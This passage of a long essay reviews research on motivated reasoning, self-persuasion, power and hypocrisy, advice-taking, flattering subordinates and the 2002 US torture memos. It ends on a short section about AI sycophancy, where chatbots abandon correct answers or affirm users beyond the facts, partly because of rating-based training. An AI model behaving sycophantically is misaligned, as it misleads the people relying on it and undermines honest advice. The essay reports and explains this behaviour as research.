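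The study is unusually clean because everyone knew that the assignment was random, so debaters had no reason to take it as a hint about which side was right. Its effects on beliefs and confidence were only about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with an average of about 0.87 in the earlier laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues review. The field result is probably the better guide to ordinary arguments, because published laboratory results tend to be too large. For example, another team exactly repeated a well-known 1995 experiment in which people negotiated over an invented lawsuit, and found a self-serving bias about half the original size. In an online study by Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), people who had to persuade others overrated their performance by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, though they also searched for flattering feedback and became more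 persuasive as their confidence rose.

The debates provide less evidence about why people persuade themselves. Debaters who already agreed with their assigned side received slightly higher scores, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect, but that result is too uncertain to rely on. Debaters also thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance explains 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 percent of the shift in confidence. So some of the effect could come from a simple mistake. People look for arguments on one side because that is their job, then judge the question without allowing for the arguments they never looked for.

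### Changing one's beliefs to fit one's conduct

People can come to believe their own excuses without trying to persuade anyone else. A minister who has always called election dates sacred may feel uncomfortable after signing an order to move one, because the act conflicts with her belief. In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that this discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, drives people to remove the conflict. Since the minister cannot easily undo her signature, she may decide that election dates were never so important.

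In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students do a tedious task and then tell the next person that it was enjoyable. They paid some students $1 for this and others $20. On a scale from −5 to 5, those who got $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more enjoyable than students who had told no lie, while those who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so the students who got it could admit to themselves that the task was dull, while the others had no such reason and came to believe what they had said. If he was right, people with a good excuse have less need to deceive themselves.

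Later researchers varied choice instead of money. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion and reminded some of them that they were free to refuse. Students who felt they had chosen to write it could not blame the experimenter, so researchers expected them to change their opinion more. Many small studies reported that they did. One from 1983, with ten students in each group, found a very large effect (*d* = 2.40).

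In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) based a preregistered replication on that 1983 study, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most places, two groups were asked to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. One group was told that this was entirely up to them, and the other was simply instructed to do it. A third group freely wrote about other university policies. Everyone then rated their support for the change from 1 to 9.

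Students who chose to write in favor of higher fees gave them an average rating of 2.60, and students who were instructed to do so gave 2.66. Choice made almost no difference to the ratings (*d* = −0.03), although the students given a choice did report feeling freer. Both groups were more favorable than students who wrote about something else, who averaged 2.14 (*d* = 0.26 for the choice group against this one). Even after arguing for higher fees, students remained strongly opposed to them.

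Critics replied that the students without a choice had still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that this could matter, but they found nine earlier studies in which such students had felt even freer and the researchers still reported the expected effect. They agree that the failure of one method does not disprove the theory. They see the quality of the older evidence as the larger problem. Only four of the roughly 100 earlier studies they list averaged more than 35 people per group.

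The students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who had chosen to write the essay, the ones who felt worst ended up least favorable to higher fees, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort changes people's minds. Students with the strongest opinions may have been both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to move. Vaidis and colleagues think it plausible that students simply persuaded themselves by spending a few minutes thinking of reasons. The study could not show whether this was the cause, because no group read the same arguments without writing them.

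### Arguments people compose and arguments they receive

Psychologists have long studied whether people are persuaded more by arguments they come up with themselves. In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving a short talk from a prepared outline while others listened. The speakers' opinions changed more than the listeners' on two of the three topics. King and Janis later found that students who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than students who read a script aloud, although the improvisers were less satisfied with how they had spoken. In 1968 Anthony Greenwald and Rosita Albert asked people to write arguments for a randomly assigned side and to read someone else's arguments for the opposite side. People remembered their own arguments better and thought more highly of them.

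People may find arguments they compose more persuasive than arguments they receive because they choose the reasons that make most sense to them and do not wonder about the author's motives. They also judge their own work leniently. In an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, participants rejected their own arguments when they thought someone else had written them. The experiments comparing composed with received arguments are old and small, and they used topics on which few people had strong feelings. No large preregistered study seems to have made this comparison when the conclusion would excuse something selfish.

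Arguments supplied by others have advantages too, since an able staff or an AI system can give a person reasons she would not have found alone. She may also put her staff's points into her own words, as many politicians do when they prepare a speech. King and Janis's improvisers did much the same, since they read the script before they spoke without it.

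## Does power increase moral hypocrisy?

One form of moral hypocrisy is judging your own conduct more leniently than the same conduct in others, as when a minister postpones an election after calling a rival's delay an attack on democracy. Psychologists also use the term for wanting to look moral without making the sacrifices that morality requires, as when the minister asks an independent panel whether to delay but plans to follow its advice only if it suits her. Many people suspect that power makes both worse. The best-known experiments support this suspicion, but they are small, and one of the three researchers fabricated data in dozens of other papers.

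### Looking fair without paying for it

In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson, each student assigned one task to themselves and another to a second participant, who would never meet them or learn that anyone had made a choice. One task could earn a raffle ticket, and the other was dull and earned nothing. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, 1997) reports that 16 of 20 students took the raffle task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral.

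The researchers then gave another 20 students a coin they could flip in private to divide the tasks fairly. Ten flipped it, and nine of those ten ended up with the good task. Honest tosses would produce a result this lopsided only about 1% of the time. About five of the ten should have lost the toss, so roughly four probably ignored the result.

In *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, the philosopher Maureen Sie (2015) describes how these students rated the morality of their choice from 1 to 9. Those who took the good task after flipping the coin gave themselves 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without flipping. Students who won the toss fairly could explain some of this difference, so in a later experiment Batson's team secretly watched the tosses. Students who flipped the coin and ignored the result still rated themselves higher (5.56) than students who did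 not flip it (3.89). The sides of the coin were labeled, so these students could not have been confused about what each side meant.

When students heard that the other participant would learn how the tasks had been assigned, 80 percent flipped the coin, but just as many as before ended up with the good task.

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) concluded in *Moral Hypocrisy* that people seem moral to themselves by not comparing their behavior with their standards. Putting students in front of a mirror, which tends to make people more self-aware, eliminated cheating among those who flipped the coin. But when the researchers had not stressed fairness beforehand, some students who faced the mirror decided that the most moral choice was to take the good task themselves. They seem to have adjusted the standard to fit the act, much as people choose whichever moral principle supports a conclusion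 they like.

Sie doubts that the students did anything wrong. If two people kneel to pick up a stranger's groceries and both spot an expensive bracelet, each has an equal claim to it. Someone who arrives a moment later does not, and the students may have thought of the other participant as a latecomer. On this view, the experimenters created the obligation to give the other participant an equal chance by suggesting that this was fairest. *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants*, a critique of Batson's work, similarly argues that the setup brings two legitimate norms into conflict, so that ordinary self-interest looks like hypocrisy.

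This is a good defense of the students who took the better task without flipping the coin. It works less well for those who flipped it and ignored the result, because anyone who thought she was entitled to the better task didn't need to flip a coin. The students who ignored the coin were a minority, perhaps one in five, and the groups were very small.

### Excusing oneself and one's group

In 2007 the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno used a similar choice to compare how people judge themselves and others. People thought taking the easier task was fairer when they had done it themselves than when they saw a stranger do it. They were also more forgiving of members of their own group than of outsiders, even though the groups had no real significance. In a 2008 follow-up, people given a distracting memory task did not favor themselves, which suggests that excusing oneself takes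 some mental effort.

The finding about groups has not replicated. The original 2007 study had 76 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated it online with 610 Americans, who estimated the number of dots on a screen and were then randomly labeled "overestimators" or "underestimators." A second experiment replaced these invented groups with 606 Democrats and Republicans. Neither experiment reproduced the original results, and FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy* lists the replication as failed. Robertson and colleagues found some favoritism toward people's own side in the invented groups and some hostility toward the other side in the political ones. People therefore seem to judge by group membership, but the pattern depends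 on the groups and is more complicated than the 2007 study suggested.

### Five experiments on power

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) varied how much power people had, which neither Batson nor Valdesolo and DeSteno had done. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* reports their five experiments with Dutch students, most of them women of about 20. The researchers predicted that power would make people stricter about other people's conduct and laxer about their own.

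In the first experiment, 61 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. Half then judged whether it was acceptable to overstate travel expenses. The others privately rolled two ten-sided dice to determine how many tickets they would get in a lottery with prizes of up to €100. Honest reports would have averaged about 50 tickets. Students who had recalled having power condemned overstating expenses more and claimed more tickets than those who had recalled being under someone's power. The difference in tickets was barely statistically significant and the difference in condemnation was not, though the evidence for the combined pattern was stronger. No student did both tasks, so the experiment could not show whether anyone broke a rule they had just endorsed.

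The next three experiments asked students how acceptable an offense was, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some judged the offense as if they had committed it, and others judged someone else who had. The researchers created a sense of power in three ways:

- 42 students took part in a simulated bureaucracy as either a prime minister, who could direct others, or a civil servant. They judged speeding to reach an appointment on time.
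- 88 students wrote about having or lacking power. They judged leaving extra wages off a tax return.
- 42 students did a word-search puzzle that contained words about having or lacking power. They judged keeping a stolen bicycle that the thief had abandoned.

The fifth experiment, with 105 students, again used the bicycle scenario and written memories, but half of the students recalled power or powerlessness that they thought undeserved. In the table, a positive gap means that students were more lenient toward themselves than toward others.

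| Offense and condition | Own offense | Others' offense | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, high power | 7.63 | 6.33 | +1.30 |
| Speeding, low power | 7.23 | 7.33 | −0.10 |
| Tax, high power | 7.57 | 6.63 | +0.94 |
| Tax, low power | 6.84 | 7.70 | −0.86 |
| Bicycle, high power | 4.43 | 2.93 | +1.50 |
| Bicycle, low power | 3.16 | 4.70 | −1.54 |
| Bicycle, deserved high power | 6.90 | 5.09 | +1.81 |
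| Bicycle, deserved low power | 4.38 | 4.69 | −0.31 |
| Bicycle, undeserved high power | 3.87 | 6.00 | −2.13 |
| Bicycle, undeserved low power | 4.29 | 5.07 | −0.79 |

Students with a sense of deserved power judged themselves more leniently than others every time. Those who recalled undeserved power were harder on themselves than on others, as were the low-power students in the tax experiment and the first bicycle experiment. Lammers and colleagues called this "hypercrisy." They had predicted that undeserved power would remove the hypocrisy, but not that it would reverse it.

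High-power and low-power students differed more in how they judged other people than in how they judged themselves. In the speeding experiment, for example, the prime ministers rated other people's speeding one point less acceptable than the civil servants did, but their own only 0.4 points more acceptable. The experiments also lacked a group with neither high nor low power, so they cannot show whether power made people more hypocritical than usual or powerlessness made them less so.

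The groups were very small, with about 13 students in each of the fifth experiment's eight conditions. Groups of that size are likely to reveal only differences larger than about *d* = 1.1, which would be a remarkable effect for a few minutes of writing. In the high-power groups, ratings of one's own and others' offenses differed by a large margin, about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations, yet two of the four differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper's sample sizes are also inconsistent. The main tests for the tax experiment and the first bicycle experiment imply 72 and 74 participants, but the stated numbers are 88 and 42. These may be reporting errors, but they are another reason to replicate the experiments.

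### Stapel's fraud and the 2010 paper

Diederik Stapel, the second of the three authors, was one of the best-known social psychologists in the Netherlands until 2011, when three young researchers he supervised reported irregularities in his data. According to Callaway's *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* (2011), he would often design an experiment with a colleague, claim to run it through contacts at other institutions, and return weeks later with data he had made up. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) reports that the investigating committees concluded he had committed fraud in 55 publications. Willem Levelt, who chaired one of the committees, wrote that they had examined all 137 of his publications and found serious evidence of fraud in ten more.

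The Levelt Committee investigated the 2010 paper on power and found "no evidence of fraudulent data or practices." The editors of *Psychological Science* reported this finding in *Retraction of “The Secret Life of Emotions”*, a notice withdrawing two other papers that Stapel had written with a colleague.

Joris Lammers, its first author, had done his doctorate under Stapel. According to *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011), in the Tilburg University newspaper Univers, Lammers wrote on his university web page that he had collected the data for the papers listed there himself or had personally overseen the work. Univers found that the list left out one paper he had written with Stapel, though not the one on hypocrisy.

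The 2010 results could overstate the effect, though it would be wrong to dismiss them as Stapel's inventions. Levelt also reported poor practices short of fraud, such as procedures that favored confirming a hypothesis, in most of the papers Stapel had co-written. No one seems to have published a large preregistered replication of the five experiments.

### Does remembering power make people feel powerful?

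No such replication exists, so the best available check is how well the researchers' methods have worked in other studies. The word puzzle in the first bicycle experiment is a form of priming, a method with a poor replication record. In three of the other experiments, participants wrote about a memory of power, which is one of the most common ways researchers create a sense of power.

A 2012 study by Burgmer and Englich reported that this writing task improved people's golf putting and darts by about 0.7 standard deviations. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested the idea with 603 people and found an effect on motor skill of only 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. These studies did not measure moral judgment, but the first replication experiment exposed a problem with the writing task.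 Independent readers rated the essays about power as far more powerful than the control group's essays (5.43 against 1.25 on an 8-point scale), yet the two groups of writers barely differed in how much they reported feeling in charge of the situation they described (3.53 against 3.27 on a 5-point scale). Writing a convincing essay about power therefore does not guarantee that the writer felt powerful. The students in the 2010 experiments did report feeling more powerful after writing, which counts in favor of those experiments.

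A 2009 study by Lammers, Janka Stoker and Stapel, which the Levelt Committee also cleared, is more closely related to the hypocrisy paper. It distinguished power over others from freedom from other people's influence. Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”*, repeated its first experiment with 295 people instead of 113. They again found that people who recalled power over others stereotyped less than people who recalled personal freedom, but the effects were much smaller and neither group differed reliably from a control group. They did not reproduce the original finding that both kinds of power make people more inclined to pursue rewards. *Social and Personal Power*, an invited reply from the original side, argued that the results largely supported the 2009 study and attributed the weaker effects to an unreliable measure and a change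 in the instructions.

Lammers and Adam Galinsky, who co-wrote the hypocrisy paper, have proposed a more general explanation for such failures. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) argues that the writing task works only when the memory comes easily, because someone who struggles to think of a time when she had power may conclude that she has little of it.

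One of their experiments used the speeding question from the 2010 paper. They asked 100 Americans to recall having or lacking power, to rate how acceptable it would be to speed to an appointment, and then to say how easy the recall had been. On average, people who had recalled power found speeding 0.32 points more acceptable on a 7-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who found recall especially easy, the difference was 1.34 points. Among those who found it especially hard, people who had recalled power found speeding 0.70 points less acceptable, though this reversal was uncertain.

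The average result is less of a failure to replicate than it seems, because participants playing prime ministers in the original study had also been only slightly more lenient about their own speeding than those playing civil servants. But the new experiment could not test for hypocrisy, because its participants did not judge other people's speeding.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The people who found recall easy may have differed in other ways, such as having more power in their daily lives. To address this, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they randomly assigned 202 people to recall either two memories or eight. Recalling power raised people's confidence when they needed only two memories (5.26 against 4.09 on a 7-point scale) but not when they needed eight (4.76 against 4.62). Ease of recall can therefore affect confidence, but the researchers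 did not run the same test for unethical behavior, the outcome most relevant here.

Other critics suspect that people who write about power guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues reply that people asked for eight memories of power should have guessed most easily, yet they showed the weakest effect. That is some evidence against the criticism, but people who have just struggled to come up with eight memories may also be less willing to do what the researcher expects.

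### Why power might make people more hypocritical

Lammers and colleagues favor entitlement as the explanation. People who think they deserve their position may feel entitled both to set rules for others and to bend those rules a little themselves. The reversal in the fifth experiment fits this explanation well. If it is right, a minister who justifies staying in office by telling herself that the country needs her could become more hypocritical, because she would also be persuading herself that she deserves her power.

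The fifth experiment may have changed more than entitlement, however. Someone who writes about power she did not deserve may remember treating people badly and feel guilty, and guilt could make her harder on herself. The researchers found that mood did not explain the results, but they asked about happiness and sadness, not guilt.

Powerful people may also pay less attention to how things look to others. A driver who never wonders why someone else is in a hurry knows only her own excuse for speeding, so she will judge the other driver more harshly than herself. This would explain why power mainly affected judgments of other people, but not why undeserved power reversed the pattern. In 2006 Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had recalled having power were nearly three times as likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it read correctly to themselves and backward to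 everyone else. But Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated another experiment from the same paper and found almost no effect.

Freedom from punishment is perhaps the most obvious explanation for the conduct of real leaders. A minister who controls the police and the budget risks less by breaking a rule than a clerk does. The students in the lottery experiment had no such advantage over one another, because they all rolled the dice in private, whatever they had just written about. Lammers and colleagues suggest that feeling powerful makes people care less about disapproval, so briefly remembering a time when they had power could have a similar effect.

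Researchers have studied discretion more directly by giving people real money to divide. In one experiment, leaders with more followers showed less principled moral reasoning, while leaders with more ways to split the money were better able to favor themselves. The effect of having more options was not explained by changes in their moral reasoning. People with wide discretion may therefore take more simply because they can, without changing their principles or needing an elaborate excuse.

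Finally, dishonest people may be more likely to seek power and get it. This cannot explain the laboratory results, because researchers assigned students to high or low power at random. But it could explain much of what people notice about politicians. News coverage could too, since journalists report ministers' lapses but not clerks'.

### Laboratory power and real power

Writing about a memory for a few minutes gives a student, at most, the feeling of having power. The simulated bureaucracy came closer to real power because the students playing prime minister had someone to direct, but it lasted only one session and gave the weakest evidence of the five experiments for the predicted pattern. None of the students had held a position for years or had a staff whose careers depended on agreeing with them.

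The features of real power missing from these experiments could make hypocrisy worse, since agreeable subordinates rarely challenge a leader's reasons and a long period in office gives her time to get used to exceptions. But office also brings journalists, courts and opponents who look for this kind of inconsistency, and a sense of responsibility that a memory task does not create. The weak results for the feeling of power therefore do not settle whether holding power corrupts people, and strong results would not have settled it either. Researchers can study real power in serving officials and managers, including how it affects their willingness to take advice, but they can rarely decide at random who gets it.

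## Motivated reasoning among officials, judges and executives

Most evidence on motivated reasoning comes from students and online volunteers. Officials and executives might reason better than these groups because they work with evidence professionally and can lose their jobs over mistakes. They might also reason worse, because they often hold strong opinions and many of their advisers depend on their favor.

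### Politicians reading performance figures

Danish city councils decide whether public employees or private companies run many local services, a question the parties have long argued about. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, used this dispute to test how politicians read figures that contradict their views. Of the country's 2,445 councilors, 954 took part. Some saw how many parents were satisfied with each of two invented schools and had to say which performed better.

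| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| One school | 107 | 32 |
| The other school | 47 | 9 |

In one experiment, councilors read about two schools. The first had more satisfied parents, but only 77 percent of its parents were satisfied, compared with 84 percent at the other. Some councilors read that the schools were called A and B. Others read that one was public and the other private, and the researchers varied whether the public or the private school had the better figures. Another experiment repeated this with road maintenance.

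When the names were neutral, about three quarters of councilors chose correctly, regardless of their views on private provision. When the labels were "public" and "private," an estimated 84 to 98 percent of the councilors whose views best fitted the correct answer chose it, compared with 38 to 61 percent of those whose views it most contradicted. The bias was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a bias of about the same size, so political experience did not appear to reduce it.

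Prior beliefs rather than wishes might explain some of this, as in other studies of political reasoning. Baekgaard and colleagues cannot rule that out, but they think motivated reasoning is more likely because they asked participants to base their judgment only on the table.

The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the bias. In a third experiment, councilors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using a table with one, three or five rows, each for a different kind of treatment. The better provider's advantage was about the same in every row. When the private provider was better, councilors who liked the correct answer found it more often than those who disliked it, and the gap grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. Councilors who liked the answer did better with more rows, while those who disliked it hardly changed. The gap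 grew by a similar amount when the public provider was better, but that increase could be due to chance, and citizens showed no such pattern. It is therefore uncertain whether more evidence increases the bias, but it did not help councilors who disliked the correct answer.

In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the team, are more hopeful about the long run. They argue that few Danish politicians could stay credible while denying clear evidence for years, though a survey that takes a few minutes cannot test this.

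Politicians can also read figures correctly but change their minds about which ones matter. In 2018 Julian Christensen, Donald Moynihan and colleagues reported that left-leaning Danish politicians usually ranked academic results below students' well-being as a goal for schools. When they saw evidence that public schools had better academic results than private ones, they reversed the ranking.

### Judges and the public

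Judges have to set aside their political views when they apply the law, unlike politicians, who are elected to act on theirs. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested whether judges can do this by giving two legal problems to 253 American state judges and 800 members of the public. In one, a law forbade leaving junk or debris in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people entering the country illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence, though this has no bearing on whether the containers were debris.

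Members of the public tended to decide according to their values. Of those who favored traditional authority and individual responsibility, 77 percent ruled against the aid workers and 41 percent against the construction workers. Among those who favored equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52 and 74 percent. Across both legal problems, members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that outcome suited their values. For judges the estimate was −5 points, with a margin of error of 12, so there was no sign of bias. Lawyers showed no clear bias either, and law students fell between these professionals and the public.

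The judges' opinions on the risks of climate change and legal marijuana divided along the same partisan lines as the public's. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience teach people which features of a case matter, and that this protects them from partisan bias only when they reason about law.

The results fit no bias about 20 times better than a bias of 10 points, but less than three times better than a bias of 5 points, so judges may have a small bias. The problems were hypothetical, and most judges agreed on the answers, which suggests that the problems seemed fairly clear to them. Judges have more room to follow their politics when a legal question calls for a moral judgment. In an earlier study, Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci found that judges tended to decide constitutional challenges to the death penalty in line with their political values. Kahan and colleagues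 object that this is not bias, because the law itself asks for a moral judgment in those cases. That is a fair defense, but it also means that judges are least protected from bias on the questions where people can most easily choose a principle to suit a conclusion.

### Do powerful people take advice?

Officials rarely have to judge evidence alone, since they can ask others. Researchers often measure how much people use advice by having them estimate a quantity, showing them someone else's estimate and letting them revise their own:

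*weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)*

If a student guesses that a university charges $30,000, learns that another student guessed $40,000, and settles on $32,000, the first student has given the advice a weight of 0.2. When there is no reason to think either person knows more, a weight of 0.5 is usually a good choice, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Most people give advice less weight than that.

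*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice. In the study closest to real working life, 208 people about to start business school rated their own power at work, and their coworkers rated how open they were to others' opinions. Coworkers tended to rate people who considered themselves more powerful as less open, but the association was weak. They also tended to rate people who took advice as better leaders.

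In an online experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars, then wrote about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. People who had written about having power gave advice on their estimates a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. They were also more confident in their first estimates, though these were no more accurate, and See and colleagues think this extra confidence explains much of the effect. The advice was always correct to the nearest dollar, so giving it more weight would have made their final estimates more accurate.

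Real advisers are sometimes wrong, so a final experiment with 126 students used advice from other students. Those who had recalled having power again gave the advice less weight. Their final estimates of tuition fees were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for those who had recalled lacking power, but this difference could be due to chance. The evidence that feeling powerful makes people less open to advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes their decisions worse. Both experiments also used a memory-writing task that is common in laboratory research on power but has a mixed record.

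Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, report that people who felt powerful discounted advice from both experts and novices, while other participants gave experts more weight than novices. They think that an expert's knowledge threatens a powerful person's standing and makes her want to prove that she knows better. When they led powerful participants to feel cooperative toward their advisers, those participants gave experts more weight again.

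The paper's second author is Francesca Gino. It was not among the four papers that Harvard wanted retracted after its misconduct investigation of her. Six of her collaborators started a project, Many Co-Authors, to collect information about the data behind all her joint papers, but the project publishes that information without checking it. Until independent researchers repeat the experiments, the claim about experts needs more caution than the general finding about advice, which See and colleagues reached without her.

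### Why subordinates become yes-men

Powerful people may also receive worse advice. In 1993 the economist Canice Prendergast published a model showing how this can happen even when a boss wants the truth.

Suppose a minister asks an adviser how many days it will take to reopen flooded polling stations. Finding out takes effort, so she wants to reward him for doing it well, but she can't observe the true answer. She can only compare his report with her own rough information. It makes sense to reward him when the two agree, because both are estimates of the same thing, and careful work will bring his closer to hers on average.

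The trouble starts when the adviser has some idea of what she thinks. To earn the reward, he should report his best guess of *her* estimate rather than what he found. In a simplified version of the model, his report is

*a* × (what he thinks she believes) + (1 − *a*) × (what he found)

where

*a* = (*s*² + *t*²) / (*s*² + *t*² + *u*²)

Here *s* is the typical error in his findings, *t* is the typical error in her information, and *u* is the typical error in his impression of her opinion. As an invented example, suppose these are 3, 4 and 5 days. Then *a* is 25/50, or one half. If he found that the stations will reopen in 10 days but thinks she believes 20, he will report 15. If she has already told him her estimate, *u* is zero and *a* is 1, so he will report 20 whatever he found.

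The minister in the model understands this and allows for it, but she can't fully correct his report because she doesn't know exactly what impression he had formed of her views. She could pay him the same whatever he says, but that would remove his reason to look for findings as well as his reason to distort them. Prendergast's main result is this trade-off between getting advisers to work hard and getting them to be honest.

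The formula also suggests two remedies. The minister can keep her opinion to herself, which makes *u* larger and brings the report closer to what the adviser found. She can also reward him for accuracy once the stations have reopened. Rewarding accuracy works for engineering estimates, but no later event will show whether postponing the election was legitimate, so the incentive to agree with her is hardest to remove from moral and legal advice.

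### Flattering chief executives

The boss in Prendergast's model allows for the distortion in what she hears, but real bosses may not. In 2011 Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern published a study of American companies based on surveys of chief executives and the managers and directors around them. Chief executives with higher social status received more flattery and agreement. Those who received a lot of both thought more highly of their own judgment and leadership, and were less likely to change strategy when their company performed poorly. The study also linked this pattern to continued poor performance and a higher risk that chief executives would lose their jobs.

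The study examined executives making consequential decisions, which the experiments on advice could not do. But it did not assign flattery at random. Chief executives who already overrate themselves may promote people who agree with them, so overconfidence could lead to flattery as well as result from it. If both happen, each would strengthen the other.

### The 2002 interrogation memos

In 2002 the Central Intelligence Agency wanted to use harsh methods on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning. Torture is a crime under American law, so the agency sought approval from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the government normally treats as binding. On August 1 the head of the office, Jay Bybee, signed two memos that his deputy John Yoo had largely drafted. One argued that physical pain amounted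 to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, a standard the lawyers had adapted from laws on medical benefits. The same memo argued that the torture ban might not bind the president in wartime and that interrogators could claim necessity or self-defense. The other approved specific methods. The agency waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month.

In a review completed in 2009, the department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates its lawyers, found that the memo on torture had left out a leading Supreme Court decision limiting the president's power. It also reported that Yoo's team added the sections on presidential power and legal defenses shortly after the head of the Criminal Division refused to promise not to prosecute interrogators. A colleague who had questioned the section on presidential power recalled Yoo replying, "They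 want it in there." The office concluded that Yoo had committed intentional misconduct and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded his duty to give independent and candid advice.

David Margolis, a senior career official at the department, overruled those conclusions in 2010. He thought the reviewers had not applied a clear standard that the lawyers could have known in advance, and had made too little allowance for the pressure after the September 11 attacks. He still found that both men had shown poor judgment, and wrote that Yoo's opinions reflected his "extreme, although sincerely held, views of executive power." The legal ethicist David Luban had been more critical, telling a Senate committee in 2009 that the lawyers seemed to have worked backward from the result the government wanted.

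If Margolis is right about Yoo's sincerity, Yoo was not a yes-man in Prendergast's sense, because he did not have to bend his views to please anyone. But officials can still get the justification they want by choosing a sincere adviser whose views already suit them. This may be harder to detect than flattery, since the adviser can truthfully say he gave his honest opinion.

Jack Goldsmith, a conservative lawyer who took over the office in 2003, withdrew the memo on torture the following year. Its replacement dropped the comparison with organ failure, but the office stated in a footnote that its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under the new reasoning. Perhaps those conclusions had better support than the first memo gave them. Keeping them is also what one would expect if the office had reached them first and treated the reasons as replaceable.

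### When having to answer for a decision helps

The lawyers wrote in secret and did not expect to defend their reasoning to the public. Having to answer to other people counters motivated reasoning only under certain conditions. One, which Kunda noted, is that people expect it before they form an opinion. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock confirmed this and added that people think more carefully and self-critically mainly when they don't know their audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people decide rather than about a particular result.

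People who have to explain their views can simply adopt their audience's views if they know them, which takes little thought. If they don't, they have to anticipate objections from several sides. Once they have committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found this pattern in 1989 when they asked people about controversial political issues. People who expected to explain themselves to someone of unknown views thought about the issues in more complex ways, but those who had already stated a position became more rigid in defending it.

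Politicians have usually committed themselves to a position long before anyone asks them to justify it. Researchers from the Danish group asked 889 councilors to compare two suppliers of elder care, using a table like the one about schools. Some also had to write an argument suited to a discussion with someone who disagreed with them. Among councilors who did not have to write an argument, an estimated 92 percent answered correctly when the correct answer fully suited their views and 57 percent when it fully contradicted them, a gap of 35 points. Among those who did, the figures were 98 and 44 percent, a gap of 54 points. Among ordinary Danes, having to write an argument shrank the gap from 51 points to 34, though that change was less certain.

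In a separate experiment, councilors who had to justify their answer spent 29 seconds reading the figures, compared with 24 for the others, which suggests that the bias did not come from laziness. The bias grew only among councilors who had been in office for at least five years, not among those elected a year before. When the figures went against the experienced councilors' views, their written arguments more often turned to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training. The researchers did not design the study to compare new and experienced politicians, so this comparison is tentative, but it fits the idea that politicians learn on the job to treat a request for reasons as a request to defend their side.

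Accountability can still influence politicians if it comes early enough. In 2012 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly selected American state legislators, warning them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and chances of reelection. Over the following months, those legislators were less likely than the others to receive a negative rating from fact-checkers, though few in either group did. The letters arrived before the legislators made the claims that fact-checkers later examined. By contrast, a parliament that questions the minister only after she has announced a delay gives her a reason to defend it.

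## What agreeable AI does to people's confidence that they are right

Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to agree with and affirm someone more than the facts warrant. A sycophantic chatbot may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or reassure someone who admits to treating a friend badly.

Language models' tendency to agree with users comes partly from training. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite evidence that these ratings can favor agreement even when the agreeable answer is no more truthful. Training can therefore make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it.

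### How often chatbots take the user's side

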